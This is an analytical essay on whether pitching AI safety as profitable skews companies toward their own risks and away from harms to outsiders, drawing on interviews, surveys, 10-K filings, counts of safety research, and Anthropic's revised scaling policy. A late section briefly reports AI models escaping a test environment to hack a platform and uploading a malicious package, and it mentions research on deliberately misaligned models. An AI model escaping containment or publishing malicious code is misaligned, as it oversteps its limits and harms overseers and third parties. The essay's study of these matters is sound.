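Most studies in the review by Deng and colleagues concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that score applicants or predict risks. In *From Values to Frameworks* (2025; online January 2026), Roberts and Zarrin studied 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, which pursue goals with little supervision. They asked the participants to reason aloud about three invented dilemmas, each of which got harder in stages.

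In one dilemma, an agent assigns jobs to a company's field workers. It gives more work to people who accept irregular hours, and its choices turn out to favor men, younger workers and people without children. Some of the agent's customers use its recommendations to set targets that affect bonuses and dismissals. The workers have no say in buying the agent, so they are outsiders to the company that sells it.

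Most participants rarely weighed values such as fairness and privacy, though Roberts and Zarrin had expected them to. Many reasoned instead from law, company policy or business practice. The researchers sorted the answers into three groups, centered on customers, technical safeguards and ethics. A software engineer with a customer-centered view said that responsibility lies with the people who use a tool, and asked whether a note-taking program would be at fault if someone used it to plan a robbery. A product manager with an ethics-centered view said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong."

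If customers are responsible for how they use an agent, the seller has little reason to think about the customers' workers. This reasoning could exclude some risks to outsiders before anyone calculates a return, as Hahn and colleagues suggest a business-case frame can do. Nobody made a business case for safety to the participants during the interviews, so they brought this reasoning from their jobs or elsewhere.

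The evidence is thin, however. One researcher sorted the answers into categories, no second person checked the sorting, and the categories overlap. For example, the paper quotes an engineering manager to illustrate thinking centered on safeguards, but elsewhere describes the same manager as consistently focused on customers. The dilemmas also mentioned customer complaints, lost business and press coverage, which may have prompted commercial answers. People who reason differently can also recommend the same thing. One product manager, who usually argued from customers' interests, made an explicitly ethical argument when it agreed with the company's long-term interests.

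### What companies would otherwise have funded

Interviews show how staff put ethical concerns in commercial terms and which concerns they have seen succeed. The interviews rarely show what a company would have funded if staff had argued differently. Wang and colleagues asked about successes and Ali and colleagues asked about barriers, but neither group set out to collect proposals and track their outcomes.

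Staff also choose what to propose. One participant told Wang and colleagues that responsible AI teams often have to take "the more ethical path of least resistance." If staff don't propose something because they expect managers to refuse, interviewers won't hear about a refusal. For example, if the staff at a manufacturer never ask for money to retrain workers, labor impacts will seem to get no support, but we can't tell whether managers would have said no.

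Retraining may also be missing from an RAI budget, even if the company spends a lot on it, because the human resources department handles it or because nobody on the RAI team knows enough about labor markets to propose it. A business case would have distorted priorities only if staff had been able and willing to make a different argument that managers would have accepted.

Silence about long-term risks is even harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues defined RAI as work on fair machine learning, AI ethics and algorithmic bias, so participants had little reason to mention the risk of losing control of a very capable system. Deng and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied RAI work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, where that concern is most likely to come up.

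The people available for interview may also be unusually comfortable with commercial arguments. For *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2023) examined 79 job postings and interviewed 14 practitioners, and they list business acumen among the skills of managers in this field. Companies may be less likely to hire or keep staff who argue only from responsibility. If so, researchers would hear mostly about business cases, even if appeals to responsibility sometimes worked better.

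Varanasi and Goyal come closest to showing what happens without a commercial sponsor. In some organizations, individuals took up RAI themselves because they felt responsible for preventing harm. They could choose the values that mattered for their own product, not only those that management had tied to the core business. But they did this work on top of their ordinary jobs and got little credit for it, and two participants said that doing both had led people to give up RAI altogether. Management's programs covered a narrower range of values but affected the whole organization.

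This resembles the earlier example, in which a pitch wins a large budget but only a small share of it is spent on outsiders. The volunteers may have devoted a larger share of their effort to outsiders, but the total was small and depended on a few people's patience. Without figures for either kind of program, it's unclear which helped outsiders more. The organizations also differed in other ways, and some had both volunteers and a management program.

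Changes in the economy offer another comparison, because a company's finances can worsen while its staff keep making the same arguments. Five participants told Wang and colleagues that good economic times brought more resources, and one said this allowed a focus on "impact rather than revenue." Three described hiring pauses and heavier workloads when conditions got worse. These accounts fit the idea that companies pay for RAI when they can afford it. But the participants didn't report whether work on outsider risks was cut first, as critics of the pitch would expect, or whether it survived because the tools and staff were already in place.

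## Surveys and company filings

Interviews describe a few companies in depth, while surveys and annual reports cover hundreds or thousands in much less detail.

### Which risks companies act on

McKinsey's claim about RAI spending comes from a survey it ran between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were people at about 500 organizations who oversee or know about AI governance, risk management or AI investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, breaks the answers down by type of risk. Respondents said which of 15 risks they considered relevant and which their organization was actively mitigating. The table groups the risks by who mainly bears the harm. Its last column comes from the previous year's survey.

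| Who mainly bears the harm | Risk | Relevant | Mitigated | Gap (points) | Mitigated a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company and customers | Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 | 55% |
| Company and customers | Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 | 53% |
| Company and customers | Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 10 | 50% |
| Company and customers | Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% | 11 | 38% |
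| Company and customers | Company's reputation | 37% | 29% | 8 | 31% |
| Mixed | Privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 | 46% |
| Mixed | Unintended actions by AI systems | 44% | 29% | 15 | Not asked |
| Mixed | Explainability | 36% | 23% | 13 | 26% |
| Mixed | Resource misuse | 27% | 18% | 9 | Not asked |
| Outsiders | Fairness | 30% | 22% | 8 | 29% |
| Outsiders | Job losses | 16% | 11% | 5 | 12% |
| Outsiders | Environmental impact | 14% | 6% | 8 | 4% |
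| Outsiders | National security | 12% | 6% | 6 | 4% |
| Outsiders | Physical safety | 7% | 5% | 2 | 9% |
| Outsiders | Political stability | 4% | 3% | 1 | 3% |

On average, 59% of respondents considered a risk in the first group relevant, and 51% said their organization was mitigating it. For the outsider risks, the averages were 14% and 9%. This gap is consistent with the worry, but a company can also have good reasons to consider an outsider risk irrelevant. Any AI system can be wrong, but one that predicts when a machine needs repairs is unlikely to discriminate against anybody or destabilize a government.

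Intellectual property infringement often harms outsiders, such as novelists whose books a company has copied, but it is in the table's first group because copyright owners can sue. Novelists can recognize their own sentences, whereas rejected job applicants rarely learn that software treated them unfairly. Companies were almost twice as likely to mitigate infringement as unfairness, which we would expect if they protect outsiders mainly when harming them costs the company money. The difference could also arise because more companies use AI to write than to choose among people.

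Job losses are harder to dismiss as irrelevant. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a separate McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents whose organizations used AI, 39% expected it to reduce the number of employees over the following year. Yet only 16% of respondents in the earlier survey considered job losses a relevant risk. The surveys questioned different people, and a company can shrink by not replacing those who leave. Such forecasts have also been too high, with 32% expecting reductions in 2025 but only 14% reporting any a year later. Even so, many managers seem to expect AI to replace workers without thinking of this as an AI risk, perhaps because they bought the system to employ fewer people.

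McKinsey emphasizes the gap between the risks that companies consider relevant and those they mitigate. If companies recognized outsider risks but refused to pay to reduce them, we would expect a wider gap for those risks. The gap is narrower in percentage points, averaging 5 for outsider risks and 9 for the first group, but a risk that only 14% of respondents consider relevant can't have a gap wider than 14 points. The gap is proportionally larger for outsider risks. For every 100 respondents who considered an outsider risk relevant, about 64 reported mitigating one, compared with 86 for risks in the first group.

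Those ratios are rough, because some organizations mitigate risks that they don't call relevant. In the previous year's survey, 9% mitigated physical safety risks, although only 6% considered them relevant. The ratios also vary within each group. Fairness, at 73 per 100, is close to intellectual property at 78, while environmental impact is only 43. So for fairness, most of the difference arises when organizations judge whether the risk is relevant, before they decide whether to mitigate it. This is consistent with the theory that presenting safety as good for business affects which problems managers notice, but also with many companies not using AI to make decisions about people.

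### Changes since the previous survey

Both critics and advocates of the pitch expect companies to start with adoption risks, so changes over time are more informative than the ranking. Work on inaccuracy has grown quickly. In an April 2023 McKinsey survey, reported in FM magazine's *Investing in generative AI is a balance between risk and reward*, 56% of respondents considered inaccuracy in generative AI a relevant risk, but only 32% were working to mitigate it. That 24-point gap has since shrunk to 3, though the comparison isn't exact because the 2023 survey had a different sample.

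By a crude count, organizations gave outsider risks less attention in the most recent survey than in the one before, both in absolute terms and as a share of the total. The count adds up the percentages of organizations mitigating each risk, which gives the number of risks that an average organization mitigated. That number rose from 2.3 to 2.5 for the five risks in the first group and fell from 0.61 to 0.53 for the six outsider risks. Fairness accounts for most of the fall, as the proportion of organizations working on it dropped from 29% to 22%.

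This is a problem for the small-wins argument. Over the same period, the average maturity score for organizations' responsible AI programs rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on McKinsey's four-point scale. If small wins spread, fairness should have been among the first risks to outsiders to get more attention.

But a single year's change is weak evidence. If both surveys had about 500 respondents, a 7-point fall is a little more than chance would usually produce, and the second survey may have reached different kinds of companies. The second survey also added two risks to the list, which may have drawn some respondents away from the others. Companies may also have felt less pressure to test for bias after the US government revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in early 2025. Work on environmental risks and work on national security risks each rose by 2 points, from very low levels.

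Respondents could also report only whether their organization was mitigating a risk, so a company that spends $20 million on cybersecurity and $20,000 on fairness counts once for each. Some of the positive answers may describe work that has little to do with AI. Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld, who leads responsible AI work at PwC, told Tech Brew (2024) that companies sometimes assume they have a responsible AI program because they already have cybersecurity or privacy practices. The high figure for cybersecurity may partly reflect the fact that companies had security departments long before AI safety was promoted as good for business, while few had a department for algorithmic fairness.

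Tinkoff and colleagues found some evidence that risk management and commercial success go together. They compared the 6% of respondents whose organizations earned the most from AI with everyone else. These organizations more often used AI to pursue growth or innovation as well as efficiency, and they were working to mitigate more AI risks. Tinkoff and colleagues single out attacks that use AI to exploit technical weaknesses and unauthorized or unintended actions by AI systems, both of which can disrupt a company's own operations. But the successful organizations also used AI in more parts of the business, so they had more risks to manage, and the group included only 92 respondents.

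### Why companies say they invest

PwC (2024) asked 1,001 US executives to rank their organization's three main objectives in investing in responsible AI. Setting the company or its products apart from competitors was in the top three for 46%, managing AI risk for 44%, building trust with customers and other outside parties for 39%, and creating or preserving value for 39%. "Right thing to do" is seventh of nine answers in PwC's chart, which seems to run from most to least common.

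Moral reasons may be more common than this suggests. Executives could name only three objectives, so one who cared about fairness might have named legal requirements instead. The Swiss firms that explained their environmental measures cited personal convictions more often than cost savings. Those firms were small or medium-sized, and their owners may have been freer to follow their convictions than executives who report to a board.

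PwC also asked companies what obstacles they faced. According to Tech Brew, 29% named the difficulty of quantifying risk mitigation as the main one, compared with 15% each for low budget priority and leaders' uncertainty about the value of the work. PwC gives the example of a scandal that never happened, whose cost is hard to estimate. Harm to people outside the company is often even harder to put a number on. The survey therefore supports the accounts of practitioners who struggled to produce convincing numbers, though it doesn't show which proposals failed for that reason.

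No published survey appears to provide direct evidence on whether the business case for AI safety changes companies' priorities. Such a survey would have to link each company's reasons for managing AI risks to the risks it manages. PwC asked about reasons, but its questions about progress covered 11 capabilities, including staff training, data privacy, cybersecurity and model testing, and none was specifically about bias or job losses. McKinsey asked about individual risks but not about companies' reasons for managing them.

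Either firm could fill this gap by adding a few questions and then checking whether companies that cite competitive advantage are less likely to work on fairness than companies of the same size and industry that cite moral reasons. A difference wouldn't prove a framing effect, since the two groups might also have different customers or missions. Still, finding no difference in a large survey would make a strong framing effect less likely.

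McKinsey suggests that companies are coming to treat responsible AI less as a matter of compliance and more as a source of value and better performance, partly because some regulations seem to have less influence than before. The share of organizations naming the European Union's data protection law as an influence did fall, from 65% to 60%. But the share naming the EU AI Act rose by 2 points to 43%, and the share reporting no regulatory influence fell from 17% to 12%, so regulation seems to matter to more companies than it did a year earlier.

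Respondents' reported benefits offer mixed support for the pitch. According to Stanford HAI, 36% said responsible AI policies had improved business operations and 30% said they had increased customers' trust. Speed is central to the pitch, but while 19% said the policies had helped them get products to market faster, 16% said the opposite. A quarter credited the policies with reducing AI incidents, but only 8% of organizations reported an incident in either year, so many respondents were probably estimating how many incidents they would have had without the policies.

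The companies behind these surveys also sell help with the problems they describe, which may affect how they interpret the results. PwC's *Are companies thinking systematically about AI risk?* (2026) notes that only 51% of companies have a formal approach to AI risk and suggests that the lack of one could be keeping the rest from investing more in AI. Low investment could just as easily explain the lack of a formal approach, since a company that hardly uses AI has little reason to formalize how it manages the risks.

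A consultancy benefits from finding that RAI is profitable and that most companies haven't done enough of it. It has less reason to distort how companies rank the risks, so the table is probably more trustworthy than the claims about returns. Commercial interest may still affect which questions the surveys include. Almost all the benefits on McKinsey's list were for the company adopting RAI, and the closest to a benefit for outsiders was fewer incidents.

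### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on US stock markets must publish an annual report, called a 10-K, that includes a section on their main risks. The Conference Board, a business research organization, examined the filings of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Its *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72% described AI as a material risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. A later count, in its *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, put the 2025 figure at 83%.

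The most common concern in the first count was reputation, which 38% of the companies mentioned. Forty-five companies warned that their reputation could suffer if AI projects failed to deliver the promised results, and 42 worried about mistakes in AI products that customers use. Cybersecurity came second, at 20%. Forty-one companies mentioned changing regulation and 24 mentioned intellectual property. The published breakdown has no category for harm to workers or the environment. Bias does appear in the filings, but the *Fortune* article *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (Vien, 2025) lists it among the reputational risks, alongside privacy problems and false outputs.

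For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 10-K filings from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4% in the filings for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024. The 2024 figure is lower than the Conference Board's, partly because the sample includes many smaller companies. The researchers then classified 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies, including the 10 largest listed US technology companies and 20 that had only just started to mention AI as a risk.

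They found that companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often, but that attention to "societal" risks was growing. The paper's abstract gives cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limitations of AI systems as examples of societal risks. Each of these can cost the company money directly as well as harm the public, so attention to them could grow without any new concern for people outside the company. Many of the disclosures were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

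Companies also have reasons to mention AI that are unrelated to how worried they are. The National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive." A company that warns investors about a risk is harder to sue when the risk materializes. Goodwin's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings* (2025) quotes Kaitlin Betancourt, a partner at the law firm, saying companies "risk being the outlier" if they leave AI out. Some of the increase may therefore come from lawyers adding AI because other companies' filings mention it. On average, companies wrote only 2.7 separate sentences about AI risk in their 2024 filings.

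### Why silence in a filing isn't neglect

A 10-K has to describe the most significant risks to the company or its securities. This standard is called financial materiality. Roughly, information is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor, so a harm to outsiders belongs in the filing only if it could also hurt the company enough to matter to investors.

The recruiting company in the earlier example expects to bear only $0.5 million of the harm that its software's bias does to applicants. If the company earns $500 million a year, investors can safely ignore a loss of that size, and the company may properly omit it from its filings. The filings would look the same whether the company spent a great deal to protect applicants or nothing at all. A competitor that mentions bias may have a serious testing program, or its lawyer may just have been careful to list the risk.

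Filings therefore show what companies tell investors about AI risk, but they can't establish that companies neglect outsiders. What investors are told matters if executives and directors get much of their information in the same form. A board that reviews a list of risks to the company would see bias as a possible lawsuit, and would probably see job losses only as a problem with morale or hiring, if at all.

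The business case for cybersecurity is easy to make. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) cites research in which companies' shares did about 14% worse than expected over the two years after an extreme cyber incident. Executives can use a figure like that to justify a security budget, but there is usually no comparable figure to support retraining displaced workers.

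Regulators can change what companies disclose. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that companies underreported climate risks until regulators intervened, and that companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance. Researchers disagree about whether the longer cybersecurity disclosures were better. If companies now write more about AI because the commission has warned them about it, they are responding to a regulatory incentive, and the pitch that AI safety is good for business may have had little influence.

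### When the rules ask about people

The European Union's sustainability reporting rules use a broader standard called double materiality. A company has to report both how social and environmental issues affect its finances and how its activities affect people and the environment. Either effect alone can make a topic material, so the harm to the recruiting company's applicants could be material even if none of them ever sued. In December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed to limit the rules to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover, but they kept double materiality for those companies.

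If this standard changed how companies think about AI, we might expect European companies to describe different risks from American ones. The Conference Board found that the large European companies in the S&P Europe 350 index emphasized the same three concerns as American companies: reputation, cybersecurity and regulation. They described bias as a cause of public distrust, which could lead to lawsuits, closer regulatory scrutiny and lost customers.

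However, the Conference Board sorted the disclosures into categories such as reputational, legal and privacy risk, which mostly describe harm to the company. Harm to people that cost the company nothing would have fitted only under "adverse consequences" or "other." The similarity between the two continents may therefore be partly due to the categories. It doesn't show that double materiality has failed, particularly since many of the reports covered years when few companies had to apply it.

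The EU's Digital Services Act requires about twenty of the largest online services to assess risks to people's fundamental rights. They published their first reports in November 2024, and had to include harms that companies can omit from a 10-K. The law covers these online services, not AI in general, but it shows that the risks a company publishes depend heavily on what the law requires.

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights also set out how a company should rank the harms it finds. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) describes three criteria for how severe a risk is: how many people it affects, how grave the harm is and whether anyone can put it right. The cost to the company isn't a criterion, and a company can't use the good it does in one place to offset a harm in another.

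These criteria would probably reverse the recruiting company's priorities and put bias first, even though the company bears only a tenth of the harm from it. An employer who gets a wrong answer from the software can complain and get a refund. Biased software might affect thousands of applicants, some of whom lose a job they needed, and the company can't easily compensate people who don't know they were harmed. The criteria are less helpful for the harm 15 years away, because nobody yet knows how many people it will affect or whether a later remedy will work.

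Companies could use this ranking without giving up financial arguments. They might choose the most severe risks first, then look for the cheapest way to reduce them or for customers who would pay for the reduction. The business case would help fund the work without determining which people it protected. A company that only added a paragraph about responsibility to its business case could still choose its projects by expected return.

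Whether companies that adopt the Guiding Principles spend differently on AI is a separate question. Allison-Hope and colleagues base their advice on experience and describe it as aspirational. One of them is a consultant and the others worked at Google, which has an interest in flexible standards. They also make something like the business-enabler pitch, advising companies to treat risk assessment as "a value-adding activity that enhances product quality and launch."

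Their advice partly conflicts with that pitch, because they argue that risk assessments should allow for "getting to no," which means rethinking a product completely or rejecting it. But ranking a harm as severe doesn't in itself give the person who ranked it the authority to stop a launch, and the EU AI Act doesn't refer to the Guiding Principles.

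## What leading AI developers research and commit to

Most companies in the surveys buy AI systems or build on other companies' systems. A few developers train the most capable models, so their research and promises affect everyone who uses those models and many other people. These developers also publish enough papers and policies for outsiders to compare their priorities with their commercial interests.

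### Safety research that improves the product

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. The papers were about building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or help people do large-scale harm. The researchers sorted them into 11 areas and asked what a company could gain from each through a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation or more useful products. From this they tentatively predicted which areas companies would pursue over the next few years.

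| Area of research | Papers | What a company could gain | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training AI on human feedback | 31 (39%) | Much more helpful products, fewer offensive replies | Stays large |
| Interpretability (how a model reaches its answers) | 19 (24%) | Help with hiring and with rules on explaining decisions | Stays large |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 (13%) | Access to high-stakes markets | Stays large |
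| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 (11%) | Evidence of safety for regulators and the public | Stays large |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 (4%) | Little yet, and fixes could make products less capable | Grows somewhat |
| Honesty of AI systems | 3 (4%) | More reliable products | Grows somewhat |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 (3%) | Help with privacy law | Grows somewhat |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI with stronger guarantees) | 2 (3%) | Little for current products | Stays small |
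| Deliberately built misaligned models | 1 (1%) | Little, with a risk of alarm, regulation and lawsuits | Stays small |
| Safety of several AI systems interacting | 0 | Agents that cooperate better, though blame for failures is unclear | Stays small |
| Controlling AI that may be untrustworthy | 0 | Possibly the freedom to use such AI | Grows somewhat |

Training on human feedback is an example of safety research that also helps sales. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Researchers developed this as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots much more helpful. Amodei told *Fortune* about similar "synergies" between safety research and what customers want. But this overlap makes the count harder to interpret, because a paper that mainly improved chatbots may count as safety research.

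Commercial value can also influence which work companies do within an area. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer feedback techniques that are ready to use over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. Debate may help people supervise future systems whose work they can't check alone, but it does little for current products. The researchers also warned that companies have a reason to design safety tests that are too easy to pass. Such tests could improve a company's reputation without preventing much harm, as forest certification sometimes does.

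Commercial value explains interpretability research less well. Few customers notice this research and it benefits products only indirectly, yet it had the second-largest number of papers. Anthropic wrote most of them, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than incentives do. The three companies sell similar products in the same market, so a large difference in what they study is some evidence that beliefs matter too.

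All 80 papers are about large-scale risks, so the count can't show whether developers favor adoption risks over long-term ones. It shows only which ways of reducing large-scale risks they publish on. It also counts a two-person project the same as a fifty-person project.

### Checking the forecast

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do little work on models deliberately built to be misaligned, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design. They suggested that governments, philanthropists or universities might need to fund these areas instead.

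A misaligned model tends to act in ways its developer doesn't want. Researchers deliberately build small misaligned models to learn how misalignment arises and whether safety techniques remove it. Delaney and colleagues thought companies had strong commercial reasons not to do this research. News of a deceptive AI system could frighten the public and encourage regulation. A company that had shown how its products might be unsafe could also be more likely to lose a negligence case.

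In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI found that models trained to give wrong answers in narrow areas, such as health advice, became misaligned in other ways too. A small amount of further training on good answers largely reversed the effect.

Similar work from Anthropic would be only weak evidence against the forecast, because Delaney and colleagues noted that Anthropic had pioneered this research and might continue it against its commercial interests. OpenAI's involvement is more surprising, but its researchers had deliberately made the models worse, so OpenAI could publish the result without saying that its products behaved the same way.

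The incentives may also have changed since 2024. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, mentions OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that uploaded a malicious package to a public Python software library. Incidents like these give customers and regulators an immediate reason to ask about misalignment. Delaney and colleagues similarly expected companies to study power-seeking more if their systems began to show it. A long-term risk can become an adoption risk as it gets closer, and companies may then have a commercial motive to work on it. But if they wait for such warnings before starting the research, they may not have time to finish it.

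The evidence on company research into interactions between AI systems is mixed. A later count of company research, which ran to March 2025, found safety research on AI agents "notably absent". But the 2024 count missed relevant work that Google DeepMind was already doing, such as Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among AI systems. Papers on Melting Pot lacked the right keywords in their titles or had a first author from outside the company. The later count had no category for safety by design, so it can't be used to test that part of the forecast. Delaney and colleagues predicted slow progress rather than none, so a few papers wouldn't refute their forecast. Testing it would take a new count with the same 11 areas.

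### The topics left to universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made the later count in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability and sorted those into eight categories.

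About 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' were on safety and reliability. Company research increasingly concentrated on testing and on alignment, or getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Strauss and colleagues conclude that only academic researchers now pay attention to ethics and bias. That may be slightly too strong, because their charts omit any category in which an institution had fewer than 10 papers. Their conclusion still fits the worry that companies neglect outsiders, since bias often harms people who never chose to use the product.

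Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for keywords on eight high-stakes topics. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers mentioned any of them. These are percentages of all generative AI papers, not just safety papers. The table converts counts to rates so that universities' larger output doesn't distort the comparison.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
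| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

*Strauss and colleagues divided each paper among institutions according to its authors.*

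Strauss and colleagues list hallucinations, the false statements that AI systems make up, among the topics companies neglect. But relative to their output, companies published twice as much on accuracy as universities did and only a third as much on misinformation. A commercial motive would predict roughly this pattern, because customers stop paying for a product that invents facts, while misinformation mostly harms people other than the customer. Without accuracy, the share of company papers on the listed topics falls to about 3%, against 5% for universities.

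For some outsider risks, however, companies and universities had almost the same rates. Both rarely studied persuasion, or advertising and hiring. Universities have nothing to sell, but they may have rarely studied these topics partly because they can't get the data. Companies can see how millions of people use their products, while outside researchers mostly have to rely on reported incidents and a few public collections of chats.

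The small number of copyright papers is harder to explain, since AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits by 2025 and their researchers had written only about two papers on the subject. But a company facing such lawsuits has good reason to investigate privately, because a paper showing that its model reproduces novels would help novelists sue. Strauss and colleagues describe this kind of secrecy as an economically rational response to litigation risk and competition.

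Companies could be doing more research on adoption risks, such as hallucinations, than their publications suggest. Delaney and colleagues point out that research which makes a model more honest may also make it more useful, so a company may prefer to keep it from competitors. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that institutions published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind.

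### Why some long-term risks get so much attention

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps partly on commercial incentives and partly on what they call "x-risk" ideology, the view that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Research on alignment and testing has roots in that concern. Delaney and colleagues note that wanting to reduce large-scale risks was an important motive for the founders of all three companies they studied. They left this motive out of their forecast because they couldn't tell how it would affect the choice between research areas, and because they thought companies might become more driven by profit.

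If founders' beliefs explain some of this work, then moral motives, like commercial ones, lead developers to address some risks more than others. In the earlier formula, m (an AI developer's moral willingness to pay) may be large for preventing loss of control of a powerful system and close to zero for preventing bias in hiring. An appeal to responsibility might then lead to more work on loss of control but do little for job applicants rejected because of bias.

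There may also be less work on long-term risks than there appears to be. The alignment category that Strauss and colleagues used covers making AI systems "functional, helpful, and harmless" as well as preventing deception and power-seeking, so it would include both a paper on getting a chatbot to follow instructions and a paper on AI systems that deceive their developers. A language model sorted the papers using only their titles and abstracts, and had to assign each to a single category. It put several papers on flattery and persuasion under alignment, and it could have done the same with papers that treat bias as a matter of a model's values.

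Beliefs, secrecy and broad categories probably all contribute, but the counts can't show how much each does. The case that beliefs matter is strongest for research with little commercial benefit, such as Anthropic's early work on misaligned models.

### The promise to pause

Research rarely prevents a company from selling anything. A promise to stop training or releasing models could be very expensive, and most of the benefit would go to people outside the company.

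Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, and the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the AI governance organization GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies. It also notes that the policy's escape clause at first applied only in an "extreme emergency", but that the second version, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

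Anthropic (2026) says that, while it lasted, the policy pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company also says it applied the required safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer promised to pause whenever it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. It turned the measures that it thinks would keep catastrophic risks low into recommendations for the whole industry. It promised to keep its existing safeguards, report on its models' risks every three to six months, and publish safety goals as targets rather than firm commitments. Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May.

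Anthropic gave several reasons. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, particularly for biological weapons, because its models passed the quick tests and the slower studies remained ambiguous. Governments had become more interested in growth and competition than in safety. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models, such as protecting a model from theft by the best-equipped governments.

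Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

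Competition can reduce the good a pause does as well as raise its cost to the company, so a developer may have reasons besides profit for refusing to pause alone. Suppose three developers are about to train equally dangerous models, and a pause would cost each of them $2 billion. Pausing together would cost $6 billion and prevent $10 billion of expected harm. If only one paused, the other two models would still exist, so it would spend $2 billion to prevent perhaps $1 billion of harm. A developer that cared about outsiders as much as about itself would refuse to pause alone but would want a rule that stopped all three.

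### What critics said

Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real. They at first disliked the change but came to see it more positively, because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than maintain a commitment it wouldn't follow. They also describe a flaw in the old policy, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level. Doing so could have forced the company to adopt expensive safeguards or pause. The loan officers in Chan's experiment had a similar reason to avoid information, and skipped explanations that might have cost them a bonus.

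But they argue that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, but they don't expect the same reaction to a report that admits high risk and defends releasing the model anyway. Other companies may also use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

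They also suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made alone, such as guaranteeing a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, or requiring its board to approve the release of very capable models. The value of these measures depends much less on what competitors do than the value of a pause does, so competition is a poor explanation for leaving them out. Anthropic may have wanted flexibility, or it may have preferred to keep money and staff available for building better products.

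Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and so made it harder for AI developers and governments to trust one another. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Both think announcing the change was better than keeping an unworkable policy, but that Anthropic should still face consequences for breaking its word.

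Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic benefited enormously from its employees' belief that the policy was binding. In the formula's terms, the promise brought a side benefit, g, for more than two years at little cost, because no model triggered a pause. Anthropic then withdrew the promise as models approached levels that might have triggered an expensive pause. We would expect this of a company that keeps a safety measure only while it is profitable. We would also expect it if Anthropic sincerely believed that pausing while competitors continued would do no good, because that belief becomes relevant only when a pause is a real possibility.

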